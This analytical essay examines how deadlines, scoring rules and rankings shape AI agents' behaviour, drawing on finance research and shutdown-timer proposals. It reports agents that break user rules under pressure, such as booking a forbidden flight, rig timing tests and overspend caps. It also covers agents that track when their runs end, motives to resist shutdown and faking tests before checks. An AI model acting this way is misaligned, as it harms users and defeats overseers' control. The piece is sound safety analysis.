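The first test used agents that plan trips. In one version, the task took more than 50 steps, compared with 10 to 20 in typical tests, and nobody corrected the agent. In another, its tools occasionally returned errors or incomplete results. Both changes made agents break more of the trip's rules. Violations of explicit requirements, such as the user's budget, increased more than violations of common-sense ones.

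This is quite different from a deadline effect, because the long version gave the agent more steps, not fewer. The agent may just have lost track of the rules as the record of its work grew.

In the main experiment, the rules conflicted directly with the user's goal. In one case, an urgently worded prompt asked an agent to get someone to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without air travel. After several searches, the agent found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, and it decided to book a flight as an exception. When the prompt lacked the urgent wording, an agent facing the same obstacle apologized and said that no permitted route was available. This is only one example, but such direct comparisons are rare.

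The next table shows the share of rules each model followed and the share of tasks it completed. If a task was impossible, a well-explained refusal counted as completing it.

| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Tasks completed, low pressure | Tasks completed, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
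| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

Jiang and Tang conclude that agents trade safety for success. This fits GPT-4o, which broke more rules and finished more tasks, and Llama's results weakly support it too. The other three models broke more rules but finished fewer tasks, so if they were attempting this trade, it failed.

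Jiang and Tang also conclude that stronger reasoning speeds up the decline. They had GPT-4o rate how strongly each model's written reasoning excused a violation, on a scale from 0 to 5. Scores rose from 1.6 for Qwen3-8B to 4.6 for GPT-4o itself. Under pressure, GPT-4o's rule-following fell by 18.0 points when it was asked to critique its own plans first, compared with 16.6 without the critique.

The evidence that pressure affects more capable models more is thin. GPT-4o and Gemini had more room to drop because they started out following more rules, and under high pressure both still followed more rules than any of the three weaker models did under low pressure. GPT-4o's relative drop (23%) was about the same as Qwen3-8B's (24%). In PropensityBench, too, a model's general ability was almost unrelated to how often it used the forbidden tool. More capable models probably write better justifications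 for breaking rules, but that doesn't mean they break them more often.

Jiang and Tang also tried shielding the planner, the part of the agent that makes decisions, from urgent wording and direct contact with failing tools. This reduced the fall in rule-following under high pressure from 22.4 points to 12.5 for Gemini, but only from 16.6 to 14.6 for GPT-4o. For Qwen3-32B, the fall shrank from 13.0 points to 4.7, mainly because the model followed fewer rules under low pressure than before. Its score under high pressure rose by less than 3 points.

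The separation helped one model considerably and the others slightly. Jiang and Tang interpret the result as confirming that agents break rules because they perceive pressure, but most of GPT-4o's decline remained after the pressure was hidden. They treat deadlines as one of several sources of pressure and don't report a separate result for them.

### Targets the agent can't meet

A time limit in an experiment may apply to the program an agent writes rather than to the agent's own working time. In an informal coding experiment, four models had to write a program that would sort up to 10,000 numbers within a set time. At the strictest settings, the limit was a tenth of a millisecond or less, which no honest solution in Python could meet. All four models cheated at least once when the task was impossible, for example by changing the time limit in the test, but none did when it was possible.

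The limit in that case applied to the program's running time and was impossible to meet honestly, even if the agent had a week to work on it. The result suggests that agents may cheat when honest work can't succeed, but not that they cheat because their own time is running out.

*EAIR* (2026) tested AI agents under pressure to meet performance targets. The agents worked together in a simulated company and handled five customer contacts over an imaginary quarter. Each agent could approve up to $20 in compensation on its own, and total payments were capped at $40. The agents broke the cap in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of those, the overspend came from several agents' payments, each within the individual limit. This kind of overspend occurred in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure, which included warnings as the agents worked. Total payments averaged $62.83 under mild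 pressure and $71.96 under strong pressure.

With so few runs, the difference between 21 and 26 could be chance. Both groups met their service target only 7.3% of the time, so the extra spending didn't help them meet it. The agents may not have decided to break a rule, since failing to add up one another's spending would have produced the same overspend.

### Do agents know how much time is left?

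A deadline can't change what an agent does unless the agent has some idea of the time. Language models have no internal clock, so they have to work out the time from their input, such as timestamps or the output of a clock tool.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested AI agents on 222 tasks, including coding, web research and exam questions. They gave each agent access to a clock and asked it to keep working for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. They set three periods for each task, the longest usually 16 times the shortest.

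| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical miss, as a multiple of the request | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how much time it was asked to spend. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. Astra kept much closer to the requested time but didn't always spend it on new work. In the 158 runs whose records Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, Astra went back over earlier work in 74 and slept until the time was up in 14. For nearly two thirds of tasks, an agent scored the same on its longest run as on its shortest.

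The agents also predicted poorly how long they would take to finish a task. Sol overestimated its time on 83% of tasks, and the other two did so on more than 60%. Their estimates were better after the task, as long as the record contained timestamps. When the researchers removed these and other clues, Sol's typical estimate went from being off by 7% to being off by more than a factor of five.

The requested time wasn't a true deadline. Agents could run over without losing their work, and stopping early could at most lower their score. The results still affect how to read other experiments, because if Fable doesn't change its behavior near a deadline, it may be indifferent to the deadline or it may not be keeping track of it.

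Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe a test called BAGEN, which checks whether agents working within a budget can estimate what they still need and warn the user when they probably won't finish within it. Such a warning is a useful form of giving up because someone can still extend the budget or change the task. In another test, TicToc, agents misjudged when their information had gone stale even when they had timestamps, so giving agents a clock may not be enough.

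### A countdown during a negotiation

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) comes closest to testing an agent's acceptance threshold. Two copies of a model, playing an employer and a job candidate, had four, five or six minutes to agree on issues such as salary, vacation and start date. Each side had its own point value for each possible outcome, and either could walk away and take an outside option.

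In one group of negotiations, the agents learned the time limit only at the start. In the other, they also saw at every turn how many seconds were left. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a version of the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 4% of the 300 negotiations in the first group ended in a deal, compared with 32% of the 300 in the second.

The agents that saw the countdown were more willing to accept offers, but they didn't make more generous ones. For an offer worth a given number of points, the countdown multiplied the odds of acceptance by 6.4. An extra 1,000 points doubled those odds, so the countdown had about the same effect as improving the offer by 2,700 points. A typical final offer was worth about 9,700 points to each side.

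This was probably a good thing, although it resembles a sponsor lowering its standards. The final offers were worth the same on average in both groups, and agents without the countdown were letting acceptable deals expire. In the earlier search example, shareholders would also have wanted a lower threshold as time ran out, and the countdown seems to have moved agents toward a sensible one. To test for the sponsor's problem in an AI agent, researchers would need a setting where the agent scores points for any deal, even one that leaves its user worse off than no deal.

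The experiment also doesn't show how the threshold changed from the first minute to the last. The odds of accepting a given offer were five times as high for agents with six minutes as for agents with four. If standards depended only on the time left, the agents with four minutes should have been more likely to accept. The longer negotiation may explain the difference, because it gives both sides more turns to settle.

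Several follow-up tests suggest that the form of the deadline matters more than the deadline itself:

- **Counting turns:** When the limit was five to nine turns and not a number of minutes, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations.
- **Urgent wording:** A reminder at each turn that the deadline was approaching, with no mention of the time left, produced even more deals than the countdown.
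- **Repeating the limit:** Restating the total time at every turn raised the share of deals only from 2% to 7%, while the countdown raised it to 23% in the same batch.
- **Keeping track themselves:** Telling GPT-5.1-chat-latest to estimate the remaining time raised the share from 2% to 36%. The same instruction slightly lowered it for GPT-5 mini, from 16% to 14%.

The countdown's effect also varied by model. It raised GPT-4.1's deal rate from 45% to 72%, but Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, stayed at about 31%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal in either condition, so its results provide little evidence about deadlines.

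PropensityBench's time messages combined a stated deadline with demands to hurry. If urgent wording alone can change a model's behavior this much, the rise under time pressure may have had little to do with time.

### Goals, rankings and bigger bets

Research on fund tournaments looks at how much variance managers take on, which is the aspect that experiments on AI agents have covered least. The most relevant result comes from *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), in which six models played games that lost money on average. When the prompt encouraged the models to set a goal, they chose the most volatile gamble 38% to 42% of the time, compared with 26% to 32% otherwise. They also went bankrupt nearly twice as often.

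The most volatile gamble had the same expected loss as the safest, so the models took on more variance without improving their average return. This behavior can be explained without a rival or a deadline, as in the earlier theory of unfavorable games.

But a player following that theory would stop on reaching the goal, whereas many of the models raised it. Counting only explicitly stated goals, they raised their target during play in 25% to 37% of games with the goal-setting prompt and almost never without it. This resembles compulsive gambling more than a fund manager's calculations about how to reach the top fifth by December.

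Agents that trade in real markets seem to behave rather differently. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two platforms that they run. On the newer one, agents bet on cryptocurrency prices, mostly with pretend money at live prices. Users set an agent's appetite for risk on a scale from one to five. Each step up added about 0.4 to the agent's leverage, which is the size of a bet relative to the money behind it. Recent gains and losses had no comparable effect.

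The agents barely adjusted to the market. Their median leverage was 5 both when prices were calm and when they were nearly six times as volatile. An agent that hardly responds to conditions that should affect its bets may not respond much to its rank either. However, the newer platform has no end date, so its agents had no final stretch in which to catch up.

The older platform would make a better test. It ran a 21-day contest in which 3,505 agents traded real money. Barton and colleagues don't examine whether agents that were behind took more risk in the last few days, but a researcher should be able to check this from the trading records. The analysis would need to account for users, who could change an agent's settings or strategy when it fell behind.

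In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for points called karma. The bottom two had the least steady results, and their average gain per round was only about 0.3 times the standard deviation of their gains. For two of the top three, this ratio was above 2. These ratios don't by themselves show that trailing agents gambled to catch up, because a low ratio can come from small gains as well as large swings. With a standard deviation of 3, an agent that gains 1 point a round on average has a ratio of 0.33, while one that gains 7 has a ratio of 2.33.

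*MemeEconomy* attributes the poor results to a harmful strategy. In that case the strategy would have caused the low rank, whereas in a fund tournament the low rank comes first and the manager reacts to it. Fund researchers had the same difficulty telling cause from effect when volatile funds finished at the bottom of the rankings.

Race games could separate the effect of being behind from the effect of a deadline. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game in which an unsafe move brings faster progress but raises the chance that the winner suffers a setback. A researcher could randomly place some agents three steps behind and others three steps ahead, then vary the number of rounds left. This would keep the best feature of the experiments on finance professionals, which assigned rank at random, and add the deadline they lacked.

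### Older models and a search for the end of the run

The models tested in PropensityBench and in Jiang and Tang's study are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current agents behave. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer models, but they measured timekeeping, not rule-breaking. The older scores also varied so widely between models that an average is little help in judging any one agent.

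Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a 2026 investigation by Von Arx and colleagues into agents that apparently came from OpenAI's internal runs. The agents used an outside signal, which the investigators called a heartbeat, to find out when their runs would end, and shared information between runs on public wikis. On this account, the agents were looking for the deadline, which is different from misbehaving because it was close. But an agent that knows when its run will end could behave differently in the final minutes, and a developer who assumes it can't tell the time would not think to check for this.

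## How far the financial evidence applies to AI agents with fixed terms

Developers usually limit an agent's running time to control costs. Some AI safety researchers also want a fixed deadline because they hope it would stop a very capable agent from gathering resources or protecting itself for the long term. But the finance studies suggest that it could also make the agent behave worse just before the deadline.

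### The case for an end date

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of why an AI might resist being shut down: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine switched off too early will fail at almost any goal, so a capable enough machine has a reason to disable its off switch, even if its only goal is to fetch coffee. It also has a reason to acquire money, which helps with most goals.

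davidad, the online name of a researcher who has run a program on safe AI at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, answered Russell in a 2022 post called *You can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow*. The proposal is a shutdown timer. Nothing that happens after the timer expires counts toward the agent's score. An agent with three days to do a job therefore gains nothing from a scheme that pays off in a month, or from persuading people to let it run longer.

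In davidad's wider plan, the main agents run for a few days at a time, and human operators decide whether to run them again. These agents hand most of their work to narrower ones with much shorter time limits.

davidad also wants the agent to care a lot about shutting down on time. Suppose the most it can gain from its task is G points, and shutting down on time is worth C times as much. A plan that guarantees shutdown scores at least CG. A plan that leads to shutdown with probability p scores at most G + pCG. The agent will therefore choose the second plan only if:

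p ≥ 1 − 1/C

If C is 100, the agent won't accept more than a 1% chance of failing to shut down, however much that would help with the task.

Critics point out that no plan guarantees shutdown. An agent can never be sure that three days have passed or that it has stopped, so it might try to keep some control over the world afterward to make certain. One reply is that if C isn't too large, the tiny gain in certainty wouldn't justify the effort. But an agent that finishes half a day early has nothing better to do with the time, so even a tiny gain may be worth pursuing.

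A timer also doesn't make the agent accept correction before time runs out. On the second day of three, the agent still has a reason to avoid being switched off. Training could also produce an agent whose real goals differ from its score, and the timer might not matter to that agent at all. davidad acknowledges this risk and hopes to rule it out with mathematical proofs about the agent's behavior, but put the chance of the wider plan working in time at only about 30%.

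Two related proposals try to deal with shutdown more directly. Conitzer considers making shutdown the agent's main goal and having it pursue the user's task only if it can't shut itself down. An agent that became dangerously capable would then use its new abilities to switch itself off. Conitzer lists many ways this could go wrong. For example, an agent trained to "always complete all objectives given" might put off shutting down until it had finished the task.

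Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent might prefer earning $5 to earning $3 if it will run for two days either way, but it has no preference between earning $5 in a two-day run and $50 in a ten-day run. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent ignores how likely it is to run for any given length of time. It would therefore have no reason to give anything up to run longer.

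### With less to lose at the end

Panageas and Westerfield's hedge fund manager avoided large gambles because a loss would put later fees at risk. A shutdown timer leaves an agent with nothing later to lose, which removes that restraint along with the motive to accumulate. davidad's reward for shutting down doesn't restore the restraint, because every plan that ends on time earns the same reward and the agent then chooses between those plans by how well they do on the task. If the task is all-or-nothing, the agent can still prefer a reckless plan. Thornley's agent can also prefer a gamble to a safe course of the same length.

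*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of AI agents in which the effect appears. An agent has a budget that rises and falls with its results, and its work ends if the budget reaches zero. The agent can't lose more than it has left, much like the owner of a limited company.

In one example, the budget is a user's patience, and the agent is about to give its last reply with 10 points left.

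| Reply | Possible results | Average for the user | Average for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The user would be better off with the moderate answer. But the agent can lose only the 10 points it has left, even if the result is −100, so it chooses the extremely detailed answer. On these numbers, it would do the same whenever it had fewer than 50 points on its last turn.

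Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that agents with small budgets are reckless when the end of the conversation is near but cautious when it is far away. They are cautious early on because an agent that loses the user also loses all the later rewards. In the paper's example, the agent gives up the risky reply only once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

The model assumes that the agent, unlike a language model, knows all the odds and calculates perfectly. It proves that a deadline can cause risk-shifting in an ideal agent, but it doesn't show how often real agents will behave this way.

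The two arguments also concern harms of very different sizes. An agent that gathers power for years could do irreversible damage, while one that rushes its last decision may only waste some of the user's money. Even if the finance findings applied fully to AI agents, they would be a reason to watch the end of a run more closely, not to let agents run forever.

### A programmer, a trader and a buyer

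How much carries over depends on the job. Consider three imaginary agents:

| | Coding agent | Trading agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fix a bug within 100 steps | Trade $100,000 for a month against nine rivals | Buy 500 laptops by Friday |
| Score | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 | 1 for first place, otherwise 0 | Rises with the money saved, lowest if there is no deal |
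| Is success all-or-nothing? | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Does failure cost the agent more than the user? | Usually, if it admits failure | No, the user can lose real money | Yes, the user can buy next week |
| Can it take risks or lower its standards unseen? | Yes, if the tests are the only check | Not easily, since there is a record of every bet | Yes, if nobody sees the other quotes |
| Does it know how much time is left? | If it sees a step count | If it has a clock | If it has a calendar |
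| Does anything after the end matter to it? | Only if later results affect its score | Only if it is scored on later months too | Only if later results affect its score |

The purchasing agent has most in common with a SPAC sponsor. A missed deadline does the user little harm, just as liquidation returns the shareholders' cash, but it gives the agent the worst possible score. Evidence that late mergers are worse than early ones is therefore a reasonable warning about this agent, even though researchers haven't shown that the deadline caused the difference.

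The trading agent resembles a trailing fund manager, and the evidence on such managers is much weaker. But the agent has a stronger incentive to take risks than a real manager does, because second place and last place get the same score and it has no job to lose after a disastrous month. The experiments that paid finance professionals only for a top-three finish may be a better comparison than the fund data.

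The coding agent has no close match in finance. Its temptation is to cheat by making the tests pass without fixing the bug, but studies of funds and SPACs mostly measured risk and deal quality. Experiments on AI agents are a better guide here, where agents often broke rules, but not clearly more often as a deadline approached.

Two of the conditions are much easier to change for an AI agent than for a person. A developer can hide the clock or use a model that keeps poor track of time. The developer can also read a record of everything the agent did, whereas outsiders rarely learn which targets a sponsor turned down. The record helps only if somebody reads it, and few users will look through 100 steps to check a bug fix that seems to work.

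### The score can matter more than the deadline

The way the purchasing agent is scored, as well as its deadline, can make it accept a bad deal. Suppose one quote arrives each day from Monday to Friday and expires that night. Compared with waiting until next week, each quote is equally likely to save or cost the user any amount up to $10,000. The table shows the smallest saving the agent would accept under three scoring methods.

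| Scoring rule | Monday | Thursday | Friday | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any deal scores 1, no deal scores 0 | Any quote | Any quote | Any quote | $0 |
| Score is the saving, and no deal counts as the worst deal | $4,800 | $0 | Any quote | $5,500 |
| Score is the saving, and no deal counts as a saving of zero | $5,500 | $2,500 | $0 | $6,000 |

With a strict pass-or-fail score, the agent has no reason to be selective even on Monday, so it has no standards to lower as Friday approaches. A sponsor turns down poor targets early on because its shares will be worth more after a good merger, and the second rule gives the agent a similar reason to wait.

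Under that rule, the agent reaches Friday without a deal 16% of the time, and in half of those cases it makes a purchase that is worse than waiting. Scoring "no deal" correctly prevents these bad purchases but raises the average saving by only about $500. Most of the improvement comes from rewarding better deals.

To find out whether the deadline causes the first agent's bad purchases, a developer would have to compare its decisions on Friday with its decisions on Monday. A developer who tested it only on Fridays might wrongly blame the deadline.

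### How training could produce a last-minute gamble

An AI agent has no use for a bonus, but it can still behave like someone who wants money. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

Suppose the coding agent could continue working honestly, write code that recognizes the tests and fakes the right answers, or report that it has failed. With invented chances of passing, its average scores might be:

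| Choice | 80 steps left | 10 steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Fake the answers | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Report failure | 0 | 0 |

Training on these scores would favor honest work early in the run and cheating near the end. The agent only has to learn which choices score well at each stage. It could learn this without anyone intending it, and without fearing shutdown or caring about its record.

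This prediction is based on how such training works, not on experimental results, and it could be wrong for several reasons. The agent may not know how many steps are left, which would make it hard to learn different habits for the start and the end. Its training may also include other tasks that reward honesty, and what it learns from them could carry over.

Agents might also cheat before the deadline gets close. If faking the answers worked 70% of the time, it would beat honest work from the first step. Most of the violations in PropensityBench came early. Agents that learn an easy shortcut may use it as soon as they get stuck, however much time they have left.

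The developer can also give an honest report of failure a score above zero. If such a report earned 0.4 in this example, the agent would still work honestly with 80 steps left and would admit failure with 10 left. A SPAC's investors can't easily do the same, because they would have to pay the sponsor for failing to find a merger, whereas the developer only has to change the scoring rule.

Fear of dismissal may make some fund managers more cautious and others more reckless. An AI agent has no job to lose, so it could take either more or less risk than a fund manager near a deadline. Language models also learn from a great deal of human writing, so they could imitate people who panic before a deadline or people who calmly ask for more time, and we can't tell which from the financial evidence.

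### Giving credit for unfinished work

The simplest remedy for the kind of gamble a trailing manager takes is to replace an all-or-nothing reward with one that rises steadily with performance. If the trading agent were scored on its return instead of its rank, doubling its risk would raise its average score only if the extra risk earned more money on average.

For the coding agent, partial credit could mean a point for each test that passes. An agent that has honestly passed seven of ten tests would then risk losing points by trying a reckless rewrite in its last few steps.

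But partial credit can make a searcher's behavior worse. If a signed contract earned half the points whatever its price, the purchasing agent would have a SPAC sponsor's motive to close a bad deal. Partial credit should go to work that is useful to the user even if the agent does nothing more, such as a tested part of a program or a list of the best quotes so far. Even then, an agent may collect the easy points and neglect the hardest part of the job, which could matter most.

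### Making it acceptable to fail

SPAC sponsors have a reason to close bad deals because they get nothing if the SPAC liquidates. Jarne Ornia and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for AI agents. In their model, a harsher penalty for the worst result doesn't help, because an agent with 10 points left can't lose more than 10, whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000. The developer has to reward a safe alternative instead.

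In the example, the developer would have to make asking for more detail worth more than 9 points to stop the agent from giving the extremely detailed answer on its last turn. But the agent would then ask a question worth 1 point to the user when it could have given a moderate answer worth 7.

An agent that gets too much credit for giving up will give up too often. If the coding agent earns 0.4 for reporting failure, it will abandon any bug it has less than a 40% chance of fixing. For the purchasing agent, the natural solution is to score "no deal" at the value of waiting until next week. The equivalent value is much harder to estimate for a piece of software or a research project.

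In September 2026, Microsoft proposed a rule of this kind in a draft code of conduct meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

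A coding agent that followed this rule would not fake its test results, assuming its rules forbid that. The rule would restrain the other two agents less, because the trading agent can double its bets and stay within its limits, and the purchasing agent breaks no rule by overpaying by $8,000 on Friday afternoon. SPAC sponsors who close poor mergers are often acting within their rules too.

Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training when it was published, and a written rule may have little effect by itself. Many models in PropensityBench used the forbidden tool even though they seemed to know the rule. The draft's effect will depend largely on whether Microsoft's training gives a model a better score for failing honestly than for getting around a rule undetected.

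### Checking the last decisions

If late decisions are worse on average, a user with limited time could check those first. For instance, the user could require the purchasing agent to get approval before signing any contract on Thursday or Friday.

The value of the check depends partly on the penalty for getting caught. In the coding example, faking the answers scores 0.30 with 10 steps left, against 0.05 for honest work. If a caught fake scores zero, the reviewer has to catch more than five in six fakes to make honest work the better choice. If a caught fake scores −1, catching one in five is enough.

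A developer who scores an AI agent's whole run after it ends can subtract as many points as they like, whereas a SPAC sponsor can't lose more than it owns. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' model leaves out this advantage, since the agent in it can't lose more than its budget.

A reviewer who gains nothing by rejecting bad work may approve it, as many SPAC shareholders do with bad mergers. A reviewer who can't tell good work from bad may lead the agent to misbehave sooner, as the poorly informed investor did with the sponsor in Luo and Sun's model.

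An agent could likewise learn to cheat just before the checks begin. Random checks throughout the run, with more of them near the end, would be harder to avoid. They would also catch agents that cheat as soon as they get stuck.

### Allowing more time

Extensions should work better for AI agents than they did for SPACs. Extensions often cost SPACs most of their cash, while a user who gives the coding agent another 100 steps pays only for the computing.

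Extending the deadline by a few steps may not be enough, though, just as one more month may not be enough for a SPAC sponsor. The agent in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' example was still reckless with dozens of rounds left. An extension is most useful when the agent can explain what it would do with the extra time.

Regular extensions would also weaken the original case for a deadline. An agent that expects twelve one-month extensions has a reason to plan for the whole year, and perhaps to persuade its user to grant the extensions. Conitzer similarly worries that operators might respond to an unexpected shutdown by restarting the system and making it harder to shut down again, which would defeat the failsafe's purpose.

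One way around this is to have the first agent stop on time and hand its notes to a new agent whose results don't affect the first agent's score. davidad similarly requires, for pauses between runs, that training not let the later agent's rewards influence the earlier agent. The drawback of a handover is that the second agent will probably repeat some of the work.

### Taking away the rankings

Finance professionals who were behind took more risk when they could see their rank. There is little evidence that AI agents care about rank for its own sake, so a developer who hides a trading agent's rank from it may not reduce its risk-taking.

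Hiding the rankings from the agents won't prevent selection for risk if the developer still uses the rankings to decide which agents to keep. Suppose ten trading agents have the same average monthly return, but the standard deviation of monthly returns is 5 percentage points for five of them and 10 for the other five. One of the riskier five will finish first about 78% of the time. A developer who copies the winner every month will soon have mostly risky agents, even if no agent ever saw a ranking or changed its behavior near the end of a month.

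The developer could judge each agent on its risk-adjusted return over a period much longer than a month. Telling good agents from bad ones would then take longer, and a company competing to release a better product may not want to wait.

### Scoring what happens later

Fund managers with more of their own money in the fund shifted risk less, and there is weaker evidence that forward purchase agreements restrained SPAC sponsors. A developer could similarly wait a month before scoring the coding agent and deduct points if its program had failed in use.

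This conflicts with the reason for giving the agent an end date. davidad's timer works because nothing that happens after it expires affects the agent's score. If the score depends on the next month, the agent has a reason to care about what happens in that month, and perhaps to influence it. A capable agent might leave behind a hidden process that keeps its program running until the evaluation, or hide faults that a user would otherwise report.

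A compromise is to score the work at the deadline, using a reviewer's estimate of how well it will hold up. The agent then has a reason to produce work that looks durable, but gains nothing from events after it stops. It also has a reason to make the work look more durable than it is, so the compromise depends on how hard the reviewer is to fool. For a bug fix or a laptop contract, an experienced person can probably judge well enough. The estimate would be least reliable for the very capable agents that davidad's timer is meant for, whose mistakes could do the most harm.
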